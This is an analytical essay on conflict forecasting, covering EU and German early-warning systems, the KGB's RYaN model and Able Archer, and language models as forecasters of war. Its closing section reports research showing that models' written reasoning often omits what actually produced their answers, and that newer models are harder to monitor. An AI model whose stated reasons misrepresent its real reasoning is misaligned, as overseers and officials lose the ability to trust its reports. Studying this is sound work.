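*The Global Conflict Risk Index 2022* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUC of 0.96 for the years 2017 to 2020. That test includes the easy cases in which a war continues, and past and current conflict were by far the best predictors. A version with 11 variables forecast almost exactly as well as one with 21. The researchers kept the other ten because they did not make the forecasts worse. They also added the political empowerment of women, which made no noticeable difference. They acknowledge that a variable can predict conflict without causing it.

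Under the European Commission's *Updated toolset for EU Conflict Analysis and Conflict Early Warning* (2023), diplomats and Commission staff propose up to 20 countries or regions, using the index together with intelligence assessments and notes on recent political developments. A country should be in one of the index's three highest risk categories, the lowest of which is "moderate-low". The EU should also have strong interests and influence there, and some opportunity to prevent or reduce violence. Directors then cut the list to ten at most, and departments can request up to five more countries during the year.

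The criteria of influence and opportunity concern whether action would work, which the index cannot show. The EU can sensibly pass over a dangerous country where it has no influence, because a high risk does not justify an action that will fail. Strategic interest is a different kind of reason because it concerns what the EU stands to lose, not how much good it could do.

The Joint Research Centre has also developed a model that forecasts violence up to six months ahead for regions within countries. Bressan (2024) reports in *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace*, a brief for the EU Institute for Security Studies, that the developers chose administrative regions over grid cells because diplomats find them easier to use, and that they preferred false alarms to underestimating the risk. This preference is reasonable if they lowered the threshold for a warning, but if they raised the probabilities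 themselves, officials can no longer weigh those probabilities against the drawbacks of acting.

### Action plans without a budget

For each chosen country, the EU's delegation (its equivalent of an embassy) drafts an action plan with help from Brussels. Staff discuss the causes of possible violence and recommend what the EU could do about them. Officials then monitor the country for two years, and the EU's ambassadors there report on how far the delegation has carried out the recommendations.

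This process and a parallel one, since merged with it, produced more than 65 reports between 2020 and 2023. The European Commission says the reports helped shape aid programmes, mediation and election observation, but it does not describe a decision that would have been different without them.

Bressan considers the selection and analysis a success, but sees the preventive action that follows as the greatest weakness. Delegations have to report on what they did, but they usually get no extra money and are not bound to follow the recommendations. Most of the money that the EU and its members label as prevention goes to managing acute crises. Bressan notes that the EU increased its preventive efforts in Georgia only after the 2008 war broke out, and made no serious effort in Mali before the crisis of 2012 or in Burkina Faso before 2015.

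These examples are weak evidence about the current system, which the Commission dates to 2014. The EU also keeps its list of priority countries secret, so outsiders can compare its spending only with other organisations' published warnings.

Bressan praises the EU for pairing a model of slow-moving risks with programmes that work slowly, such as education and youth employment. The timescales match, but that does not show that the programmes prevent war. In their review of the index's variables, Schvitz and colleagues noted that research had found no systematic relationship between unemployment and conflict, and unemployment was among the weakest predictors in their own tests. A jobs programme might still reduce violence in a particular country, but officials would need other evidence to expect that.

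### PREVIEW and the Bundeswehr University

Germany's Foreign Office has a crisis early warning division called PREVIEW. According to a set of Foreign Office slides, *KI in der Krisenfrüherkennung* (Mangelsdorf, 2020), its task is to use indicators to identify political, economic and social developments that could turn violent. This is meant to give the government more time and therefore more options.

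The defence ministry had similar ambitions. In a press note (BMVg, 2020), it announced an AI system that would collect and sort large amounts of data and display the results on a map for its analysts.

The Bundeswehr University in Munich, which belongs to the armed forces, has a Center for Crisis Early Warning (CCEW) that brings officials and researchers together. CCEW's *Symposium Report 2025* (2025) describes talks on models that recognise patterns in conflict and migration, and on "nowcasting", which estimates current violence before all the reports are in. The centre and the Foreign Office also gave practical seminars on forecasting.

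It is harder to find out what ministers do with the results. PeaceLab's *Crisis Early Warning* (2021) argued that the Foreign Office had invested heavily in analysis but still needed to connect it to political decisions. The think tank SWP (2018) had already distinguished the problem of recognising a crisis early from that of communicating it to busy leaders. SWP researchers later ran a pilot project with the PREVIEW division, but they kept their discussions with foreign ministries confidential and based their study on public sources.

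Spending could show indirectly whether warnings affect decisions, but the think tank GPPi (2021) found the German data on crisis prevention opaque. German officials have access to forecasts, including those from VIEWS, but there is little public evidence that a forecast has changed a decision.

### What officials want from a forecast

In March 2025, the Joint Research Centre and the EU's diplomatic service held a workshop in Brussels for 124 officials, researchers and others. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of the policymakers who took part. Most used quantitative data regularly, but few used AI tools. They cited a lack of access, training and time, and doubts about data quality. People who attend a workshop on forecasting are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, who may use AI tools even less.

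According to one presentation, policymakers gave little attention to early forecasts from random forests. Users wanted to know who would fight in a conflict, how many people it would affect, and what it would do to society and the economy. Some decision makers trusted intelligence from human sources more than a model's forecasts.

Participants also asked for models that officials can understand. Such models might make officials more willing to believe a forecast, but would not tell them what to do. Researchers could test the effect of explanations by giving officials a mixture of accurate and inaccurate forecasts and attaching an explanation to a random half. Explanations that made officials believe both kinds more often would be increasing trust without improving judgement. The experiment should also record which action each official chose, because an explanation that lists the model's main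 inputs could lead officials to assume that changing those inputs would change the outcome.

Bressan draws on research, including the book *Warning about War* (2019) by Meyer, De Franco and Otto, which suggests that people who give warnings need to be credible and to understand the constraints and trade-offs that decision makers face. A model's developers may have an excellent forecasting record but know little about what a minister can persuade a cabinet to approve.

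Some analysts told researchers that the only threshold that matters is 51%, or "more likely than not". Waiting for that threshold would rule out most useful prevention. If acting costs $1 billion and a war costs $100 billion, waiting for a 51% risk makes sense only if acting prevents fewer than about 2% of wars.

Officials can also be too trusting. The workshop report states as a finding that a dollar spent on prevention saves up to $103, without mentioning the assumptions behind that estimate.

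### Missing remedies or missing will

People who work on early warning often say that governments fail to act either because forecasts do not tell them what to do or because they lack the political will. The newsletter *AI can predict war. But will we act in time?* takes the second view: "We're not short on foresight; we're short on political will and practical mechanisms". Bressan is more sceptical of this explanation, because nobody should expect leaders to act on vague warnings from unclear sources. The explanation is also hard to disprove, since any failure to act can count as evidence of a lack of will.

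The threshold rule described earlier makes the disagreement more precise, because its cut-off depends on how often the action works and how large a loss the government counts, as well as on the cost of acting. Suppose a model forecasts a 10% risk of a war that would cost $100 billion, and acting costs $1 billion. Four officials might reason like this:

| Official | Risk the official believes | Share of wars prevented | Loss the official counts | Cut-off | Decision |
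|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the forecast and the remedy | 10% | 25% | $100 billion | 4% | Act |
| Distrusts the forecast | 3% | 25% | $100 billion | 4% | Wait |
| Doubts the remedy | 10% | 5% | $100 billion | 20% | Wait |
| Counts mainly losses at home | 10% | 25% | $10 billion | 40% | Wait |

Only the last of the three officials who wait lacks political will, though critics could accuse all three of it. That official's reasoning may be common, because most of the damage from a war falls on countries other than the official's own. In the model that Britain's foreign ministry paid for, Britain receives only about a fortieth of the benefit of stronger prevention.

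We cannot tell from the timing of spending which official was in charge. The EU may have done more in Georgia after war broke out because it was following the headlines. But once a war is certain, the risk exceeds every cut-off in the table, so an official who had distrusted the forecast or doubted the remedy might also have started to spend then.

The EU's experience counts against the simplest version of the first explanation, because its action plans tell delegations what to do and follow-up is still weak. However, recommending an action does not show that it works. Participants in the Brussels workshop complained that forecasters have no systematic way to use what is known about past interventions, and called for a database of those interventions.

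Research on mass atrocities has the same problem. Uppsala University's *Agenda, Monday 15 June (Stockholm)*, the programme of the 2026 Data for Peace conference, says that datasets can predict atrocities with 97% accuracy, but that there is little systematic knowledge of what prevents them. The accuracy figure means little without the base rate. If atrocities happened in 3% of cases, never predicting one would also be 97% accurate.

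The conference panel proposed using risk forecasts to find cases in which an atrocity was likely but did not happen, and then studying what prevented it. This is a good way to find candidates, but at a forecast risk of 10%, about 90 out of 100 countries would avoid an atrocity without any help. Researchers would have to compare the countries that avoided atrocities with countries at similar risk that did not.

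Officials' estimates would help to separate the two explanations, missing knowledge and a lack of will. Before deciding, officials could write down how likely they think a war is, how often the proposed action would prevent it and how much a war would matter to their government. The EU could also run an experiment with its delegations. Some would receive evidence of what the recommended action had achieved elsewhere, some a reserved budget, some both and some neither. If the evidence alone led to more preventive work, missing knowledge was part of the problem. If delegations did nothing even with good evidence and a reserved budget, a lack of will would be the more likely explanation. Because the trial would measure what delegations do rather than whether wars break out, it would not need thousands of cases, but with about ten new countries a year it would still take several years.

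For now, the best-documented obstacle in the EU is that delegations have no dedicated money and no obligation to act. Bressan recommends agreeing on plans and funds in advance, as aid agencies do for floods. This would remove the obstacle, but governments would still need an action whose benefits are as well known as those of giving cash to poor families.

### Using forecasts against opponents

A government that learns where unrest is likely could send mediators or arrest the opposition's leaders. A forecast that does not identify the causes of unrest does not show which response would reduce the risk, and a repressive government may care more about staying in power than about preventing deaths.

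The way forecasters count violence could make repression look like successful prevention. The EU's index counts a year as violent only if at least 25 people die. If a government jailed thousands of protesters and killed 20, the data would show a year without conflict.

The EU limits who can see its forecasts. The Civil Protection Knowledge Network's *Launch of the revamped Science4Peace portal* says access is for EU staff and for member states' officials who already work with the EU's diplomats on crises. Other international organisations can apply, and some products are available only to selected EU staff. These limits do little to prevent misuse of forecasts in general, because VIEWS and ConflictForecast publish local forecasts that any government can consult.

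Donors who respond to a warning by training or equipping a repressive government's police can strengthen that government. The European Commission accepts that careless action can worsen instability, and its rules call for checks on whether EU programmes might do harm.

Officials in democracies can misuse forecasts too. SWP warned in 2018 that leaders and analysts can manipulate each other for political ends. A minister might press analysts to play down the danger in a friendly country, and analysts who favour intervention might exaggerate a danger. Recording the forecast before the discussion begins makes both kinds of manipulation harder to hide.

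NYU CIC's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace* (2026), the report on the Data for Peace conference, raises the question of whom early-warning systems serve and belong to. People in a threatened district could use a warning to leave or seek local mediation, but their government could read the same public warning and treat them as suspects.

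## The KGB's computer model of a Western nuclear attack

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, was building a system to warn of a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its NATO allies. Unlike most of the systems described so far, it had no track record, because no such attack had ever happened. A government that acts on a false warning from those other systems can usually stop and try something else, but the Soviet Union could have responded to a warning of nuclear attack by attacking first.

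The KGB called the programme RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The West learned of it from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain and defected in 1985. The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in 2015. Censors removed many details of the Board's sources, including some on the computer model, so outsiders can't fully check the report's account of the model.

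### A score for Soviet strength

In the late 1970s, the KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without a computer. According to the Board, the model went into use in 1979. It combined 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date, and the Politburo received a monthly report.

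The model expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security |

In a partly censored passage, the Board mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But it found no evidence that the Politburo had based any plans on the model, and could not tell how much the score influenced Soviet leaders. The Board suspected that these leaders found a single number persuasive because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

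The model measured only how strong the United States and the Soviet Union were, so its score was not a probability of attack. The forecast also depended on the KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might attack if it became much stronger than the Soviet Union, which the model did not test. There was some historical evidence against this assumption, since the United States had been the only nuclear power until 1949, and far stronger in nuclear weapons for years afterwards, without attacking. The analysts could have argued that President Ronald Reagan was more dangerous than earlier presidents, but then the risk depended on American intentions, which the model did not measure.

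### What officers had to look for

The other part of RYaN was a search for signs that an attack was coming. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later the Soviet leader, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for war. Warning of a nuclear attack became the KGB's top priority. In February 1983 its London office received a standing order with seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe the order in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated East German intelligence files with commentary. Officers had to find out where British leaders might take shelter, check how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the heads of churches and banks. They also had to report every two weeks, even when they had nothing new.

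A later catalogue listed 292 indicators, including unusually full car parks at the White House, officials abruptly leaving receptions, and the mass slaughter of livestock. Many were reasonable to watch, because a government expecting a nuclear war might well collect blood and move its leaders. But a sign is informative only if it is more common before an attack than at other times. If each indicator had a 5% chance of appearing in a month when no attack was coming, about 15 would appear in such a month on average.

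The KGB could not know how often blood drives precede nuclear attacks, but it could have counted how often they and the other warning signs happen in peacetime. That would at least have shown which signs were too common to be useful.

### How the reports confirmed the fear

Gordievsky called RYaN "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Headquarters asked for signs of an attack, officers abroad sent what they could find, and headquarters became more worried and asked for more. According to the Board, none of the London officers who worked on these reports believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought their own office might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow.

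In March 1984 the London office sent Moscow a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about an exercise with cruise missiles at Greenham Common, an air base in England. The information came from a British newspaper. KGB officers normally did not name their specific sources in reports, so readers at headquarters could easily mistake a newspaper story for secret intelligence. When London reported a local appeal for blood donors, headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

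An invented example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose analysts in Moscow put the risk of attack at 1%, and believe that an alarming report is three times as likely if an attack is coming. If they treated four reports as independent, they would multiply the odds by $3^4 = 81$, from 1:99 to 81:99, which is a risk of 45%. But if officers send such reports whether or not an attack is coming, the reports contain no information and the risk should stay at 1%. The analysts could not discover the mistake by reading more reports, only by learning why the officers had sent them.

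The Board says that even harmless information from public sources entered the RYaN database. The Board did not know exactly which data the computer model used, so nobody can say how much this information changed the score. In 1988, American intelligence analysts thought the model's results might themselves have made KGB headquarters more anxious.

### A forecast that nobody could score

Nobody could calculate RYaN's recall or AUC, because there were no attacks. High accuracy would have meant even less than it does for forecasts of rare events such as civil wars.

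Waiting for more data would hardly have helped. If one analyst puts the risk of attack at 5% a year and another at 0.1%, the chance of five years without an attack is 77% on the first estimate and 99.5% on the second, so five quiet years favour the second estimate by odds of only about 1.3 to 1. Even if the risk had been 8% a year, the chance of no attack in the 34 years between the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 and 1983 would have been about 6%.

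The lack of an attack could also mean either that the fear was unfounded or that Soviet vigilance had deterred the Americans. An officer who believed the second could treat every peaceful year as a success for RYaN.

Soviet leaders eventually became less afraid. The Board thinks this was probably mainly because they had expected an attack for more than two years and none had come. The programme continued after their fear had eased. Schaefer and colleagues publish monthly RYaN reports that continue until April 1989, more than a year after the two countries had agreed to scrap their medium-range nuclear missiles.

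### Precautions that look like preparations

In the feedback described so far, a forecast distorts the evidence for the next forecast but does not change the danger. A forecast of war can also make war more likely if one side takes precautions and the other mistakes them for preparations to attack. (An earlier section gave a formal account of forecasts that change outcomes.)

This could have happened in November 1983. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to place new nuclear missiles in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that these would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise tested new release procedures and simulated a move from normal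 readiness to a general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that some features of the exercise matched the KGB's indicators of a coming attack.

The Board reports that the Soviet air force stopped all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some forces were on 30 minutes' notice around the clock. A country would have good reason to do all this whether it feared a surprise attack or was planning one. Six years later, the Board still could not tell whether Soviet forces had been preparing to strike first or only to retaliate.

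If American forces had gone on alert in response, Soviet officers would have had another sign of a coming attack. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, recommended against raising the alert. The Board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told Perroots how worried Soviet leaders might be.

The rule for deciding when a risk justifies action can include this danger. Suppose a nuclear attack would do a country 100 units of harm, and an alert would do 0.1 units of harm but halve the harm from an attack. The alert is then worthwhile whenever the risk of attack is above 0.2%. If the alert also frightens the other side, adding one percentage point to that risk, the cut-off rises to 1.2%.

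The risk of attack that would justify a first strike depends on how much damage the enemy could still do in return. If an enemy first strike would do 100 units of damage and retaliation would do 80, striking first makes sense only when the risk of being attacked exceeds 80%, even for a government that cares only about its own losses. But a general who believed that retaliation would do only 20 units of damage would strike at any risk above 20%. Soviet military writings held that the side that struck first would have an overwhelming advantage. That belief would have made a false warning much more dangerous, and the model could not show whether it was true.

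### Two readings of Able Archer

The Board had little doubt that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviet Union, and concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" in 1983. It criticised American intelligence estimates from 1984 for confidently dismissing the Soviet fear as propaganda. But it admitted that the depth of the fear was hard to gauge, and that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

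In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles argues that Able Archer did not bring the world close to nuclear war. He uses East German, Czechoslovak and other Eastern bloc records, in which RYaN appears as an unfinished research project. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. East German and Czechoslovak military intelligence treated Able Archer as an exercise, and an East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo's first meeting afterwards dealt only with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said that the exercise had never come to the Politburo's attention.

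Miles also points to a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once. Commanders who expected an attack might have been slower to agree.

Much of the case that war nearly broke out comes from Gordievsky, who remembered an urgent KGB telegram in early November about an alert at American bases. Miles reports that nobody has found this telegram in the archives. Later authors often relied on Gordievsky directly or on each other, which made the evidence look more independent than it was, and the KGB had made a similar mistake with its own reports.

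Some of the evidence against a war scare is also uncertain. Miles says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the stage of using nuclear weapons, when leaders who feared an attack would have been most alert. According to the Board's dates, aircraft were grounded until 10 November, which would weaken this argument. Many Soviet records remain closed, and former officials may not want to admit that they panicked. Schaefer and colleagues note that no RYaN report from November 1983 is available.

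The evidence that Soviet leaders nearly launched an attack during Able Archer is therefore weak. There is better evidence that they feared a surprise attack at some point in these years, because they took precautions that required sacrifices. The navy required submarines on duty to be able to launch their missiles within 20 minutes, down from four hours. In 1984 the Politburo refused to lend army trucks for the harvest, which it had last refused to do before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. William Casey, the director of the CIA, told Reagan that such sacrifices made the Soviet fear look more genuine.

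### Acting without knowing which reading is right

An intelligence service can reduce the risk of a vicious circle without settling what happened in 1983. It can require officers to name the source of each report, say how common the sign is in peacetime, and give their own estimate of the danger. A report of a blood drive would then include a note that it came from a local newspaper and that the officer thought it meant nothing. Some of RYaN's users recognised the need for checks. In 1984 Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, called for constantly assessing whether an apparent crisis was real.

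The Board recommended that analysts give each plausible explanation two weights, one for how likely it is and one for the danger of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose American analysts had been 80% sure that the Soviet fear was propaganda. The remaining 20% chance that it was real would have been enough to justify changing a NATO exercise, because wrongly dismissing the fear might have helped start a nuclear war, while wrongly believing it might have made the exercise less realistic than NATO wanted.

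The same reasoning would not have justified a Soviet first strike, even though wrongly dismissing a real American attack would have been disastrous. A first strike would have started a nuclear war and could not be undone, whereas NATO could restore a modified exercise to its original form the following year. The National Security Council did keep Reagan and other senior figures out of Able Archer to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

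Talking to Soviet leaders also made sense whether or not their fear was real. Reagan reacted to the American list of warning signs by suggesting that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat" (National Security Archive, 2013). He wanted to meet them and find out, and held his first summit with Gorbachev in November 1985.

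## Language models as forecasters of political events

The KGB's model gave one score, for an event that never happened. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give a probability for almost any event that someone can describe in a sentence, so researchers can test its accuracy on thousands of events. By late 2026 the best of these systems forecast general questions about as accurately as the best human forecasters, but there is much less evidence on how well they forecast war. They also write out reasons for their forecasts, though these are not a reliable record of how a system reached its number.

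### From a question to a probability

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that forecasts the answers to questions such as whether a given politician will be president on a given date. At each step, the language model records a probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. It then chooses an action, such as searching the web or looking up data, and uses the result in the next step. After at most ten steps, it submits a probability.

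Murphy runs this process five times and averages the forecasts, because different searches turn up different evidence. On one question, all five runs began at 50% but diverged to a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

The system can't submit a probability below 2%. This limit hardly matters for most elections, but the monthly risk of violence after ten years of peace is about 0.2%, so the system would have to overstate that risk at least tenfold.

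### Level with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, consists of questions about events that haven't happened yet. Its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a price or the average of many people's forecasts serves as a probability. Its dataset questions come from templates applied to records such as share prices and ACLED's conflict data. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

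Language models are compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

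Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and have not competed since. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The newer systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

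The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by giving bots and ten professional forecasters the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the ten best bots scored against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

| Season | Bots' score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
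| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot led a separate Metaculus contest, the Summer 2026 Cup, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

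### What a language model adds to a market price

A system that is given a market price can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 reliably beat the price it was given. Murphy's system beat a simple baseline that used market prices for market questions and base rates for dataset questions, but its advantage was statistically significant only on the dataset questions. Its lead over the market price could have been luck.

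Many questions that matter to an aid agency, such as whether fighting will reach a particular district, have no prediction market. A language model can still forecast the answers, but probably less accurately than the leaderboards suggest, because Murphy's system did substantially worse on market questions when it wasn't given the market price.

A model can also improve a forecast that is better than its own. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested four models without web search on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, yet combining the two improved on the existing forecasts by about 3%. In the simplest version, the combined forecast is

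$$h = g + \lambda\,(f - g)$$

where $g$ is the existing forecast, $f$ is the language model's and $\lambda$ is the weight on their disagreement, which the researchers estimate from past questions. If a market says 70% and the model says 55%, a weight of 0.20 gives 67% and a weight of 0.03 gives 69.6%. Those were roughly the average weights for the markets and crowds with the fewest and the most participants. Models seem to add most where few people have already thought about the question.

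Showing a model the existing forecast before it answered cut its contribution by about half. An agency that already has a statistical forecast should therefore get the language model's forecast before showing it the statistical one, and then compare the two. The gain was smaller and no longer statistically significant on a later set of 1,173 questions.

### Questions about conflict

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of the questions in an early version of ForecastBench came from the conflict dataset ACLED. These questions follow a few templates about whether violence will increase in a given place. The main rankings combine conflict with subjects such as share prices, so they don't show how well a system forecasts wars. Tiwari and colleagues report conflict separately and found that adding language models to statistical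 forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.155 to 0.149, but on only 72 questions.

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked whether conflict deaths in 22 countries would exceed 130% of their recent level over the next 30 days. They did in 20% of the 660 test cases. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

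| Forecaster | F1 without recent conflict data | F1 with recent conflict data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression on 11 measures | – | 0.40 |
| Always predicting escalation | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The language models' predictions seem to have depended on countries' reputations. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language coverage per violent event, such as Myanmar and Somalia. GPT-4o predicted it in none of the 120 cases from the four countries with the most coverage, and so missed the October 2023 escalation in Israel. Adding recent data made both models' predictions worse overall.

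These results provide little evidence about the systems at the top of ForecastBench, because both models are old and neither could search the news. In the first column, they received only a country's name and a date. In the second, they also received three months of event counts, which is less than the regression had.

More information did not reliably help older models either. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave Llama conflict statistics, economic data and the forecasts of machine-learning models for five countries. Llama's F1 score was 0.28, or 0.38 when it also had to diagnose what made the forecast uncertain and follow an instruction matched to that diagnosis. Deaths escalated in 21% of the cases, so always predicting escalation would have scored about 0.35.

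News may improve language models' forecasts most in countries that get plenty of coverage. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), giving GPT-4 retrieved information more than halved its average error in forecasting deaths in Israel, but made no difference in Ethiopia and slightly increased the error in Somalia. ConflictForecast partly avoids this weakness because most of its articles are translations of local media.

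None of these studies compares VIEWS or ConflictForecast with a current system that searches the news. To make that comparison, researchers could ask such a system before each month begins how likely conflict deaths are in every country, and score the hard cases separately. This would show whether a model that can read about a mutiny or a cancelled election gives better warning of a first war than one that relies on counts of past deaths or news topics.

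### Leaked answers and easy questions

Waiting for events to happen takes months, so developers often test systems on past questions while trying to hide what happened next. Paleka and colleagues show how the answers can leak:

- A model may know about events after its official cutoff date. GPT-4o normally said that its knowledge ended in October 2023. When the researchers told it that the cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November, though it might have guessed the date from earlier reports.
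- Websites change old pages without changing the date. Search engines also rank old pages using what people later found important. A search for "Wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.
- The choice of questions can reveal the answer. One dataset contained only questions settled by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a "yes" could have settled that question so early.

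Filters reduce leakage but don't eliminate it. In Murphy's test, an audit flagged later information in 1.5% of the search results that had passed the filters. At that rate, a run with 40 results has about a 45% chance of including at least one leak, assuming leaks are independent, though a leaked detail might not reveal the answer. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system was indistinguishable from superforecasters on past ForecastBench questions, but the live results are stronger evidence because the outcomes could not have leaked.

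Live tests still reveal little about skill at forecasting rare events, since always predicting peace earns an almost perfect Brier score. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 toss-up questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups scores about 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows nothing about the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the toss-ups scores about 0.10. The second forecaster ranks higher, though a foreign ministry might well prefer the first.

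### Probabilities that do not fit together

Researchers can find some forecasting errors before the outcome is known. The probability that a war breaks out and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 100%, and a war that kills at least 5,000 people can't be more likely than one that kills at least 1,000. Language models often break these rules because they answer each question separately.

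*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such errors by treating probabilities as betting prices. If a model gives a 60% chance to a coup and 60% to no coup, a trader can sell a bet on each for 60 cents, pay out one dollar whatever happens, and keep 20 cents. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test to stock-market forecasts and finds more inconsistency when the questions have richer logical connections. A plan for a war with several possible outcomes depends on many connected questions, so it may be especially vulnerable to inconsistent forecasts.

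Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with access to news. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically differed from 100% by around 22 points. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts for related questions, along with the reasoning behind each, and revise them together. This reduced the inconsistencies by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9%.

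Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A model that gave every war a 0% chance and every peace a 100% chance would pass every consistency test. But if forecasts are inconsistent, at least one of them must be wrong. This makes the tests especially useful for events such as nuclear war, for which there is no track record to check forecasts against.

### Asking what an action would change

Officials can ask a language model what will happen if they send mediators, which they can't ask of VIEWS. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on "if" questions and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute is now preparing a better test.

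Even a correct answer to such a question may not show the effect of the action. In the earlier example of 100 crises, peacekeepers seemed to raise the risk of war because the UN mostly sent them to severe crises. Forecasters could ask separately about severe and mild crises, and a language model can easily repeat this for thousands of combinations of circumstances. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no study of how well it works. The method still requires someone to identify the circumstances that matter. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in a strategy game. Unlike in a real war, researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

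### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Unlike a random forest, a language model can explain its forecast with a page about troop movements and past coups, but that page may not describe what produced the number. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, inserted hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. A forecasting system could similarly copy a market price and then cite opinion polls in its explanation.

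Newer models may leave out even more of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Some of the forecasting studies give similar grounds for caution. Llama made 210 identical forecasts regardless of what had happened, so justifying one of them by citing recent events would have been misleading. When Nemkova and Indukuri replaced the model's diagnosis of its own uncertainty with a random one, F1 fell only from 0.38 to 0.34, a difference that could be due to chance. Tiwari and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence was no better than guessing at predicting when it would beat the existing forecast (AUCs between 0.46 and 0.50). Its past results on similar questions were a better predictor (AUC 0.68).

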